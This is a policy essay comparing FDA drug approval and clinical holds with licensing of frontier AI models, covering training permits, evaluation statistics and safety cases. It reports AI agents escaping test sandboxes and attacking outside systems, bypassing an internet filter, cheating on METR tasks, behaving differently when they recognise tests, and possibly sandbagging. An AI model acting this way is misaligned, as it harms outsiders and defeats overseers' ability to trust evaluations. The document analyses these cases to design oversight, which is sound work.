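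The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal is closer to a drug trial. *Safe before sale*, a discussion paper that drew on interviews with 20 experts, suggests that regulators consider small-scale releases in real but controlled conditions before a model goes on the market. The regulator would supervise these releases and use the results to decide what to monitor later. The paper also recommends endpoints, which in a drug trial are the outcomes that the company and the FDA agree in advance to measure. Without endpoints, a limited release might just be an early product launch.

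The paper doesn't specify how large these trials should be, but simple statistics could help regulators decide. Suppose 1,000 people use Osprey and none suffers a serious accident. At the usual 95% confidence level, this shows only that the accident rate is below about 3 in 1,000 users. If 100,000 people use it without a serious accident, the limit falls to about 3 in 100,000. A regulator could choose the highest rate it would tolerate and calculate how many users the trial needs. The calculation assumes that trial users resemble later ones and that every accident is reported, and it doesn't cover deliberate misuse.

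The two designs also differ in when the agency can refuse approval. Under the Ada Lovelace Institute's plan, the regulator would receive information throughout training but couldn't refuse approval until the model was about to go on the market. Agencies for fields such as medicine would then decide whether to allow particular high-risk uses. At every approval stage, the developer would have to prove that the model was safe.

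The institute wants the first approvals to be fairly easy to get, with strict rules on sharing information, so that regulators can learn what to require. Regulators would set fixed standards once they had agreed on reliable tests. The institute reasons that the FDA also learned much of what it knows by running its approval gates. This plan is more realistic than expecting a new agency to write a complete Certification Basis for its first model, but regulators would examine models least strictly when they understood them least. Salvador similarly concedes that an early version of his system might leave out the gate before training.

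The AI Now Institute's 2024 report on the FDA focuses more on the powers an agency needs than on the sequence of steps. In a passage that Salvador quotes, it says that control over entry to the market gives the FDA "a big stick". On this view, even a well-designed small-scale trial would be weak regulation if the agency could not block the model's release afterward. The report also says that setting rules in advance would give companies more consistency than the current "whack-a-mole approach", in which regulators respond to problems one at a time.

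### The stages that developers already use

Much of Osprey's path would be familiar to a frontier developer. Companies already plan a model, train it, and set aside time to red-team it before release. Salvador argues that his phases match this routine so closely that developers wouldn't have to change it much. He is too optimistic about the forecasts and the secure data centers, but the match suggests that the phases themselves are workable.

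Some developers had also tied their own precautions to a model's capabilities before he wrote. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 defined levels of capability and required a "safety buffer", so that the company would define the next level before its models reached it. OpenAI published a similar but less explicit framework that December.

The main difference from licensing is that the company sets the standard, judges the results and can cut the process short. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had pressured its safety team to "speed through" tests of a new model to meet a launch date. Under either scholarly design, the developer would have had to delay the launch until the regulator was satisfied. The Ada Lovelace Institute found the oversight of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, weaker than the FDA's oversight of high-risk products in every respect it considered. It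 also cites research from other industries in which companies' self-assessments were consistently worse than assessments by accredited outsiders or governments.

Salvador suggests that even a weak gate might help. Even if an agency based its decision on the developer's own records and assumed they were true, the developer might test more in the hope of a quicker approval. Such a rule would make it harder to skip a stage to meet a launch date. But the developer would still choose the tests and could choose easy ones.

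## Should a regulator be able to stop a model before or during training?

A license that applies only at release does not address harm a model causes during training or testing. In drug law, the investigational new drug application (IND) and the clinical hold let the FDA block a drug's first human trial or stop a trial already under way. An AI regulator with similar powers could block or halt a training run long before the developer applied to release the model. Events in 2026 make a good case for letting a regulator halt dangerous work, but a weaker one for requiring permission for every large training run.

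### What a drug company files

*Investigational New Drug Application*, Part 312 of Title 21 of the federal regulations, requires a drug's sponsor to submit a plan for the coming year (eCFR, the government's online edition, as of June 2026). The plan explains why the sponsor wants to study the drug, what kinds of trials it will run, roughly how many patients will take the drug and which severe risks the animal data suggest. A protocol for each study sets out the doses and safety checks. The sponsor also submits manufacturing and animal data and identifies the people who judged from the animal results that human trials would be reasonably safe. It must disclose whether any country has withdrawn the drug for safety reasons.

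The FDA asks for less in Phase I than it does later. A Phase I protocol can be little more than an outline, as long as it details critical safety measures such as blood tests. The sponsor doesn't need final specifications for the drug. The agency reviews Phase I plans mainly for the volunteers' safety. In Phases II and III, it also considers whether the trial is scientifically sound enough to support an application to sell the drug.

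During the trials, the sponsor may not promote, test-market or commercially distribute the drug, and it needs written permission to charge patients for it. Such rules would have made it much harder for Merrell to distribute thalidomide as research.

If the FDA does nothing within 30 days of receiving an investigational new drug application (IND), the IND takes effect and the trial can begin. The sponsor can start later studies under the same IND without another 30-day wait, once it has sent the FDA each study's protocol and an institutional review board has approved that protocol.

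### How a clinical hold works

The FDA can hold a Phase I trial if it would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators aren't qualified, if their brochure on the drug is misleading or incomplete, or if the sponsor has given too little information to assess the risks. It can also hold a trial for a life-threatening disease if the trial excludes men or women because the drug might affect their fertility or future children. In Phases II and III, the FDA can also hold a trial whose design clearly can't meet its objectives.

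A full FDA hold stops every trial under an investigational new drug application, and a partial hold stops only some, according to the trade-press article *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (Pink Sheet, 2023). When the FDA holds a trial that has already begun, no new patients may start the drug, and those already taking it should stop unless the agency decides that continuing is safer for them.

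Unless patients face an immediate and serious danger, the FDA must try to settle the problem with the sponsor before it orders a hold. It can give the order by telephone, but it must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. To get the hold lifted, the sponsor sends a complete response to the agency's concerns, and the FDA has another 30 days to reply. Even if the FDA misses that deadline, the trial stays on hold until the agency notifies the sponsor that it may resume, according to the eCFR.

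A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can ask the FDA to reconsider. One company, Regenxbio, sued in November 2019, claiming that the agency had given it neither a reasoned explanation nor advance warning, and the FDA removed the hold two months later. In more serious cases the agency can terminate an IND. It normally gives the sponsor 30 days to respond first, but it can act without waiting if the drug presents an immediate and substantial danger.

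### How often the FDA uses this power

In fiscal year 2013, the FDA's drug center received 1,410 new applications to test drugs in people (INDs) and put 125 of them (8.9%) on hold within the first 30 days. Holds are thus more common than the word "rare" in the FDA's public guide implies. Reviewers most often cited problems with the drug's chemistry and manufacture, then the clinical plan, then the animal toxicology. More than half of the held INDs became active within a year.

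Even this rate understates the agency's influence, because it leaves out problems that sponsors fix before the agency imposes a hold, for example by improving their safety checks after a telephone call. According to FDA guidance on clinical holds, the agency can resolve most potential holds by discussing them with the sponsor first, especially those about poor monitoring of patients.

Total holds have risen since then. Pink Sheet counts 380 at the drug center in fiscal 2022 (259 full and 121 partial), up from 198 in 2012. These totals are hard to turn into a rate because a hold can apply to a trial that began years earlier. They are also hard to compare with other counts. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018) reports 360 full holds for fiscal 2017, while the later article gives 234 full and partial holds combined for 2018, probably because the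 two articles count different things.

The FDA's biologics center, which reviews vaccines and gene therapies, may be a better guide to how a regulator treats an unfamiliar technology. It put 26% of applications to begin human trials (INDs) on hold in fiscal 2021, but only 8.4% by the third quarter of fiscal 2024, according to RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024). An FDA official attributed the drop to earlier meetings with sponsors, new internal procedures and better staff training. The center's director had earlier said that gene and cell therapies drew so many holds partly because inexperienced companies left out key information, and partly because of his own staff's workload. An AI regulator should probably expect to refuse or delay many early applications for similarly ordinary reasons.

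### What the AI version would look like

An IND gives permission to test a drug in people. A chemist doesn't need one to make a new compound or try it on laboratory animals. A law requiring permission to train a model would go further than drug law, because it would regulate how the product is made.

The main reason to let a regulator intervene before or during training is that a model can be dangerous as soon as it exists, because someone could steal and misuse it. Carpenter and Ezell see little to prevent that except intellectual property law and cybersecurity. They ask whether a developer should need approval for a large training run, for certain later changes to a model, or for running a data center that trains and stores regulated models, but they don't settle the question.

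Under *Certified Safe*, the regulator would have to explicitly approve a training application like Osprey's, so the developer would have to wait if the regulator missed a deadline. The plan would match security to a model's predicted abilities by grading data centers on the attackers they could withstand, from moderately skilled thieves to a government's hackers. Similar rules would cover any other place the developer stored the model, as well as the passwords and code that gave access to it. A regulator can inspect all of this before training begins, even if nobody yet knows how the model will behave.

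During training, the developer would run small tests very often, medium-sized ones fairly often and the full set on a regular schedule. If the developer ran the full set every 20 days, a dangerous ability that appeared the day after a full test could go unnoticed for 19 days. A sensitive enough daily test might reveal it within a day. At each checkpoint the developer should also give the model some extra training for the test, because an unfinished model may have abilities that don't show up otherwise.

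The board could halt training if a model improved far faster than predicted, or if the revised forecast would probably have led the board to refuse permission at the start. The FDA's grounds for putting a drug trial on hold suggest several more.

| Ground for holding a drug trial | Possible counterpart for a training run |
|---|---|
| Unreasonable and significant risk to patients | The model could do serious harm if it escaped or someone stole it |
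| Unqualified investigators | Staff or data centers that can't protect such a capable model |
| Misleading or incomplete brochure | False or selective reports of checkpoint scores |
| Too little information to assess the risks | Forecasts that the regulator can't verify |
| Design that can't meet the trial's objectives | Tests too weak to detect the abilities they are meant to find |

An order to stop training wouldn't be enough, because the latest checkpoint would still be on the developer's computers, where employees could use it and thieves could copy it. A hold would also need to restrict the use of saved checkpoints, much as the FDA takes current patients off a drug as well as stopping new ones from enrolling.

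### Two failures during testing in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorized, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring program worked.

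Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

These incidents support the claim that models can harm outsiders before anyone decides to release them. But a permit to train would not have prevented either one unless it also covered tests. The closest equivalent of an IND would require developers to file the plan for a dangerous evaluation and show that the agents couldn't reach outside systems. A reviewer might well catch a misconfigured test, and the FDA often puts trials on hold for similarly technical faults. Someone who read only the plan, though, could miss a mistake in how the developer set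 up the computers, so the regulator would need to inspect the test environment too.

A power to halt would have helped with the attack on Hugging Face only after somebody noticed the problem. The attack took place on July 11–13, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), but OpenAI didn't find out that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20. A regulator that relied on OpenAI's reports would have had no reason to intervene before then. After that, it could have stopped similar tests and decided when they might resume.

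The incidents also complicate the case for more testing. A regulator that requires developers to measure hacking ability before release also requires them to run agents that are trying to hack something. Drug trials have a similar problem, because researchers can't learn whether a drug is dangerous to people without giving it to some of them. The FDA therefore reviews a trial before it starts as well as the results afterwards, and an AI regulator would need to do the same for its riskiest tests.

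### When developers stop themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some of their own work. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), OpenAI announced a two-week pause that August in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

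OpenAI paused training again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) traces the pause to September 20, when an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer, when agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

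OpenAI's August pause resembled a partial clinical hold, and its September pause was broader than an order to stop training would have been. The pauses show that a leading developer can interrupt expensive runs at short notice, which weakens any claim that a legal power to halt would be unworkable. But OpenAI chose when to stop, which work to stop and what evidence would be enough to start again, and its competitors could carry on in the meantime. After a clinical hold, the sponsor can't restart until the FDA decides that the problem is fixed.

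The September escape happened about three weeks after OpenAI started its largest run. It may have occurred in a different run, but an outside reviewer could have looked for this kind of failure before any training resumed. For instance, the reviewer could have asked OpenAI to show that its internet filters worked against an agent trying to get around them.

That September, OpenAI also proposed that safety cases should come before further frontier training. A safety case for training would be narrower than one for release, since it wouldn't have to cover everything that millions of users might do. The developer would need to show evidence that nobody could steal the model, that the model couldn't reach outside systems, and that staff would notice and stop the run if the model's abilities exceeded the forecast. For example, records showing that skilled testers had tried and failed to break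 out of the training environment would support the second claim, but an escape like the one on September 20 would refute it for that environment.

A safety case is probably a better basis for permission than predicted scores alone, because it requires the developer to explain what will happen if the predictions are wrong. If the developer approved its own safety case, its planning might improve, but this wouldn't be approval regulation.

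### Predictions made before training

Nobody can reliably predict everything a model will be able to do. The amount of computation planned for training predicts a model's general performance better than it predicts a particular ability, such as finding flaws in software. When a checkpoint does better than expected, the developer may not be able to explain why, and *Certified Safe* doesn't require an explanation.

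This is a serious objection to a system that approves or refuses training runs mainly on forecasts, but less of a problem for one that concentrates on precautions. The FDA requires the sponsor of a Phase I trial to have a starting plan, close monitoring and enough evidence to justify the first doses. The sponsor doesn't have to know whether the drug will work or what all its side effects will be.

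An AI regulator could also set a safety margin based on a developer's past forecasting errors. Suppose a developer predicts that a model will solve 45% of a set of hacking tasks, but its earlier forecasts were too low by as much as 20 percentage points. The regulator could require security suitable for a model that solves 65%. The developer might pay for protection it doesn't need, but better forecasts could reduce that cost in future. The margin wouldn't cover abilities that the tests didn't measure, so the regulator would still need frequent checks and the power to halt training.

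### Training that never really ends

Developers keep training a model and give it new tools after the first large run, so it is hard to define the "training run" that a permit would cover. Requiring a new permit for every change would leave developers waiting much of the time, but requiring none after the first would let a developer get permission for a modest model and turn it into a much more dangerous one.

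Drug companies change their plans too, and the investigational new drug (IND) rules handle this in a workable way. One IND can cover several phases. The sponsor must file an amendment before it raises the dose beyond the existing protocol or significantly increases the number of subjects. It can report a minor change to a Phase I trial in its annual report instead. If patients face an immediate hazard, it can change the protocol before notifying the FDA.

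An AI permit could cover a whole development program in the same way. The developer would file an amendment before it used more computation than the permit allowed, gave the model internet access or moved it to a less secure data center. The developer could tighten security or remove a dangerous tool immediately. OpenAI's August pause applied to one kind of reinforcement learning, which suggests that developers can already sort their training into categories that a permit could use.

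A drug company may start an amended trial without waiting for the FDA, but only after an institutional review board has approved the change. AI developers have no equivalent board with legal authority over their experiments, so this arrangement would be weaker for AI in this respect. A legislature that let developers amend experiments without waiting for the regulator, but did not create such a board, would leave most changes to the developer's own judgment.

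### What should happen if the regulator is late

The 30-day clock protects drug companies from a slow agency, but it also lets a trial start because the FDA ran out of time. Congress ended silent approval for the sale of new drugs in 1962, but the FDA still allows it for the first trial in people. In its 1987 notice on the IND rules, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the FDA explained that it had designed the hold procedures for a process that gives reviewers little time.

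A short deadline can also cause unnecessary holds. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that the agency may begin rounds of questions on the 29th day, and that some trials never come off hold. He said some suspect the agency does this to buy time: "These questions always hit at the end of the ninth inning." Scheineson's law firm represents companies, so he has reason to emphasize delays, but his complaint makes sense, because an overworked reviewer who must allow or stop a trial by tomorrow may well stop it.

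Under silent approval, a training run can start if the regulator doesn't respond to the application. Suppose an AI regulator receives 25 applications, has time to read 20, and would find a serious security flaw in one out of ten. All five unread runs would then start, including an average of 0.5 flawed runs. If silence meant refusal instead, an average of 4.5 sound runs would have to wait. Silent approval is therefore the better rule in this case only if a flawed run does less than nine times as much harm as delaying a sound one.

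Silent approval, which lets work begin unless the regulator objects in time, is plausibly safe for a Phase I trial because the trial involves a small group of volunteers under close medical supervision and the FDA can still stop it later. It is much less plausibly safe for a frontier model in an insecure data center, since one theft could give criminals or a hostile government a permanent copy. A law should therefore require explicit approval before a new frontier run and allow silent approval only for small changes to a program the regulator has already reviewed.

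Explicit approval would also be easier to manage for AI than for drugs. The FDA's drug center received 1,960 INDs in 2025, excluding some types, according to FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*. A regulator that covered only the largest training runs would receive far fewer applications, though each might take more work. It should still have a deadline, and if it missed one, it should have to give the developer written reasons and a new date. Otherwise it could block a run indefinitely without having to defend a decision.

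## What evidence could show that a model is safe enough for the next stage?

A regulator with the power to stop a model still needs test results that separate safe models from unsafe ones. Drug trials can provide this kind of evidence about drugs because of their design. A trial has an agreed endpoint, subjects who resemble future patients, and a control group that shows what would have happened without the drug. It also has hundreds or thousands of subjects, and one subject's reaction does not affect another's.

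Drug reviewers also know which harms to look for. Carpenter and Ezell note that a subfield of cancer research studies the heart damage that cancer drugs can cause, so reviewers can define the injury, count it and estimate how badly it will affect a patient.

AI tests have some of these features, but the common ones lack at least one.

| Type of AI test | Endpoint | Control group | Population | Independent subjects |
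|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (a fixed set of tasks) | Clear score, but only a stand-in for harm | Sometimes an older model or human experts | Tasks that researchers chose | Many tasks, often similar |
| Red-teaming | Often no agreed measure of success | Rarely any | Hired testers, not real attackers | Few testers, who may share methods |
| Limited release | Incidents, if someone defined them in advance | Usually none | Real users, but selected ones | Many users |
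| Randomized trial of people with and without a model | Whether each person completes a task | People without the model | Volunteers | Dozens to hundreds of people |

A benchmark score resembles a surrogate endpoint in drug research, which is an early measurement, such as tumor growth, that stands in for the outcome people care about, such as survival. According to Carpenter and Ezell, regulators in some areas of medicine now approve most or all new drugs on the basis of surrogates, though experts still debate whether they should. An AI regulator could reasonably use surrogates too, but someone would have to check that high scores correspond to real danger, as one research team has done for biology.

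### A randomized trial in a biology laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing yet to a clinical trial of a frontier model's risks. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

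For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and the participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included useless ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous questions.

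The primary endpoint was completing the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62, P = 0.759).

This result doesn't show that the models were harmless, because the interval includes both a large drop in success and an increase of more than two and a half times. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need roughly 700 people, a normal size for a Phase III drug trial.

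The other results point to a modest benefit. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% without it), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

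These findings suggest that benchmarks exaggerated the danger from novices at the time. Leading models already outscored experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, and a panel of experts and forecasters had predicted that AI would raise success from 12% to 27%. But a novice may not recognize a wrong answer, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences. Someone with more training might have benefited more from the same models, so the trial is weak evidence about skilled attackers.

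The study is also weak evidence about current models. When it began, participants used Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and several OpenAI models, including o3. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 were added partway through, which is a little like changing the drug in the middle of a trial. The researchers published in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by that November Anthropic had released Opus 5.5. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the worst that frontier models could do.

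A regulator could still copy the design. The team registered its endpoint before the trial and its analysis plan before anyone knew who had used AI, and counted dropouts as failures. To keep the results current, the regulator could repeat a shorter version with each generation of models, or use a large trial to find which benchmarks predict real success and rely on those.

### How many clean trials are enough?

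Some harms are so serious that a regulator would want proof that they almost never happen. If a model causes a certain harm in a fraction *p* of its uses, the chance of not seeing that harm in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. This gives what statisticians call the rule of three: after *n* trials without the harm, the regulator can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 3/*n*.

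If no patient in a 3,000-person Phase III trial has a particular side effect, the trial rules out a rate above about one in 1,000. To show that a model fails less than once in a million uses, a developer needs about three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one test fails.

Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. At that rate, a model that handled 100 million requests a day would fail 100 times a day. This might be tolerable if the failures were rude answers, but not if they were working instructions for a biological weapon.

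Unlike a patient, a model can be copied, so a developer can run many trials at once. With 1,000 copies, three million one-hour tasks would take 125 days. Making the trials independent is harder. Suppose a developer wrote 100 scenarios, ran each one 30,000 times with small changes, and saw no failures. If the changes never affected the outcome, the developer would in effect have tested only 100 cases, and the rule of three would rule out only failure rates above 3%.

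Nor does the rule cover deliberate misuse, because an attacker looks for the one request that works and then repeats it.

### Models that recognize a test

A test is also less useful if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and it has become common. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases where the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

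Li and colleagues also measured directly how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, a model that guessed would rank the pair correctly half the time. The 12 models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. Because the models were asked, the results don't show how often they consider the question on their own or act on the answer.

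There is some evidence that models act differently when they think they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment with a task that tempts a model to cheat. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

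OpenAI found the opposite pattern in its own models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the company tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with their behavior in similar real programming work. All six did worse on the test than in real work, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57 to 84% of test cases, but in only 5 to 24% of real ones.

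The results depended on what the model thought the test was for. Models that guessed correctly respected the warning 61% of the time. Those that thought the test was checking whether they would resist malicious instructions hidden in the material respected it in only 23% of attempts. The researchers matched tests to real cases only approximately. Still, if recognizing a test makes one model look safer and another more dangerous, a regulator can't correct for this by subtracting the same amount from every score.

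Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model often recognized tests without saying so. The company examined a later version, Mythos 5.2, with tools that read a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of the audit records, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic didn't say whether those choices made the model look better or worse, which is what a regulator would most need to know.

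The effect on licensing could be severe. In the worked example of 1,000 models, unsafe models passed each test 30% of the time, and three passes were enough to reach odds of 99 to 1 that a model was safe. If unsafe models recognize the test and pass it 90% of the time, while safe models still pass 95% of the time, each pass multiplies those odds by only 95/90, or about 1.06. Three passes then raise the odds from 9 to 1 to just 10.6 to 1, and the regulator needs 45 passes to reach 99 to 1.

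If a model is dropped after one failure, only about 90 of the 900 safe models pass all 45 tests, along with roughly one of the 100 unsafe ones. The net value of releasing these models is about 3 units, down from 504 with the better test. At the earlier price of 0.2 units per test, no developer would start testing, because the first test alone would cost more than the developer could expect to earn.

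Misunderstandings can also make safe models fail, which would keep many of them from the next stage. If safe models passed only 60% of the time and unsafe ones 30%, the regulator would need to require four passes, and only about 117 of the 900 safe models would pass all four. Better tests would therefore help much more than additional tests of the same kind. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has been trying to make its tests more realistic, but the company concedes that its models may notice tests more often than its researchers can detect.

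### A measurement that depended on how to score cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

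METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

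METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. If a license had required extra safeguards for models above 50 hours, the same test results would have put GPT-5.6 Sol above or below the threshold depending on which number was used.

A drug regulator would insist on a scoring rule chosen in advance, like the one Hong and colleagues chose for people who dropped out. METR had such a rule, and it would have prevented the developer from picking the most convenient number. But the rule couldn't show what the model was able to do, because a model that cheats on a task may be unable to do it honestly or may have found a quicker way.

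METR still concluded that the model wasn't far beyond its competitors and couldn't fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. That judgment seems sensible, but it was based on several weak sources rather than a decisive test. An AI regulator would probably have to decide many cases this way.

METR also found the model's obvious misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behavior. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Fewer side effects in a drug trial are normally good news, but a clean record for an AI model could mean either that the model is safe or that it has become better at hiding what it does.

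### Risks that nobody can put a number on

All of these calculations require the regulator to know which harm it is counting. Carpenter and Ezell think this may not be possible with AI. They draw on the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. For example, a regulator might know that a model could help someone attack a power grid but have no sound basis for deciding whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a million.

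Carpenter and Ezell also describe a deeper problem, which is that nobody can list every danger a model might pose. Other writers call this radical uncertainty. Red-teamers mostly test for dangers that people have already imagined. Banking regulators had the same difficulty before the 2008 financial crisis, when their stress tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Developers already describe the largest risks in words rather than numbers. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. A regulator can't use "low" in a calculation that requires odds of 99 to 1, or tell whether another company means the same thing by it.

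The difficulty of estimating a model's total risk is a strong objection to copying the statistics of drug approval. It is a weaker objection to requiring approval, because a developer that releases a model without a license faces the same uncertainty and makes the decision anyway. Uncertainty also doesn't justify refusing every model. Carpenter and Ezell warn against adopting the strictest possible rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world, and they want regulators to also consider how people would respond to a danger. The regulator would need evidence that is useful even when nobody can estimate the total risk.

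### Safety cases

A safety case can make very rare failures easier to test by dividing one claim into several. Suppose a developer must show that a model does serious harm in fewer than one in a million uses. Testing this directly takes about three million trials without a failure. The developer could instead show that the model attempts the harm in fewer than one in 1,000 uses, and that a separate monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000 attempts. Each claim takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and multiplying the two rates gives one in a million, with at least 90% confidence that both claims hold.

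The multiplication works only if the monitor catches real attempts at least as reliably as staged ones. A model that hides its worst behavior most carefully would break that assumption. Li and colleagues similarly argue that a safety case relying on tests that models can recognize must account for the possibility that the model behaved differently because it recognized the tests.

The simplest safety case is that the model can't cause the harm in question. METR relied mostly on this argument for GPT-5.6 Sol, because it considers limited capability the main thing preventing a catastrophic loss of control over current models. The argument will be harder to make as models improve. It can also fail if a model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's 2026 risk report says models could do this on human instructions or by their own choice.

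### Access to the inside of a model

Researchers can check some of a model's behavior without relying on what it writes. In a test of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing a test. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model then became modestly more willing to cooperate with some harmful requests, which suggests that ordinary tests had made it look slightly safer than it was.

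Another possible explanation is that the model recognizes misuse partly by detecting signs that a request is staged. If so, the researchers had removed something that would also protect real users. The suppression also had little effect on awareness that the model didn't express. When Carpenter and Ezell wrote in 2024, it was unclear whether researchers could learn much about large models from such methods. Developers now use them on models they release, so a regulator should be able to demand the results and the access needed to repeat the work, but it shouldn't yet treat the results as proof that a model is safe.

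### Independent testers

A developer that tests its own model has an interest in the result. METR is an outside organization, but it tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions. It also acknowledges OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing conclusions about risk if they depended on private information, and it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

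A licensing law could solve this problem fairly easily by giving testers the right to send their full findings to the regulator and letting the developer remove only trade secrets from the public version. It could also give testers longer and deeper access. METR writes that a traditional evaluation before release can't establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because that requires access to the developer's internal systems.

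### A standard that rises with each phase

A regulator could also ask for stronger evidence as more people gain access. The rule of three gives a rough way to set the size of each step. After 1,000 users without a serious incident, admitting 10,000 more could lead to up to about 30 incidents. If those 10,000 had none, admitting another 100,000 could again lead to up to about 30.

The regulator can lower this risk by taking smaller steps. If each phase only doubled the number of users, the worst case would be about six incidents per phase. Growing from 1,000 users to 100 million would then take 17 steps instead of five.

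Early phases can also show testers what to look for. In July 2026 OpenAI described incidents with a new model that could work on its own for long periods. The company had released the model only to its own staff. It paused that use and turned the failures into new tests. OpenAI reported that models that improved on those tests also behaved more safely in real use. This gives some support to learning by stages, although OpenAI chose the tests and judged the results itself.

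Standards that rise with each phase suit only harms that a society can survive a few times while it learns. A regulator can't accept a worst case of even six engineered pandemics to get better statistics. Rising standards also fail against misuse if the early users are all trusted customers, since a phase without incidents wouldn't show what criminals would do with the model. For catastrophic harms and this kind of misuse, the developer would have to show before the first phase that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm or that its safeguards withstand skilled attackers. The regulator would have to accept or reject that evidence without the large samples that make drug trials convincing.

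## How can a general-purpose model be approved without a defined use?

The FDA decides whether a drug does more good than harm for patients with a particular disease. A cancer drug too toxic to give people with headaches can still pass that test for people who would otherwise die. A general-purpose model has no comparable defined use to judge it by. People use it to write essays, fix software, ask about chest pain or look for ways into a bank's computers, and its developer can't list every use in advance.

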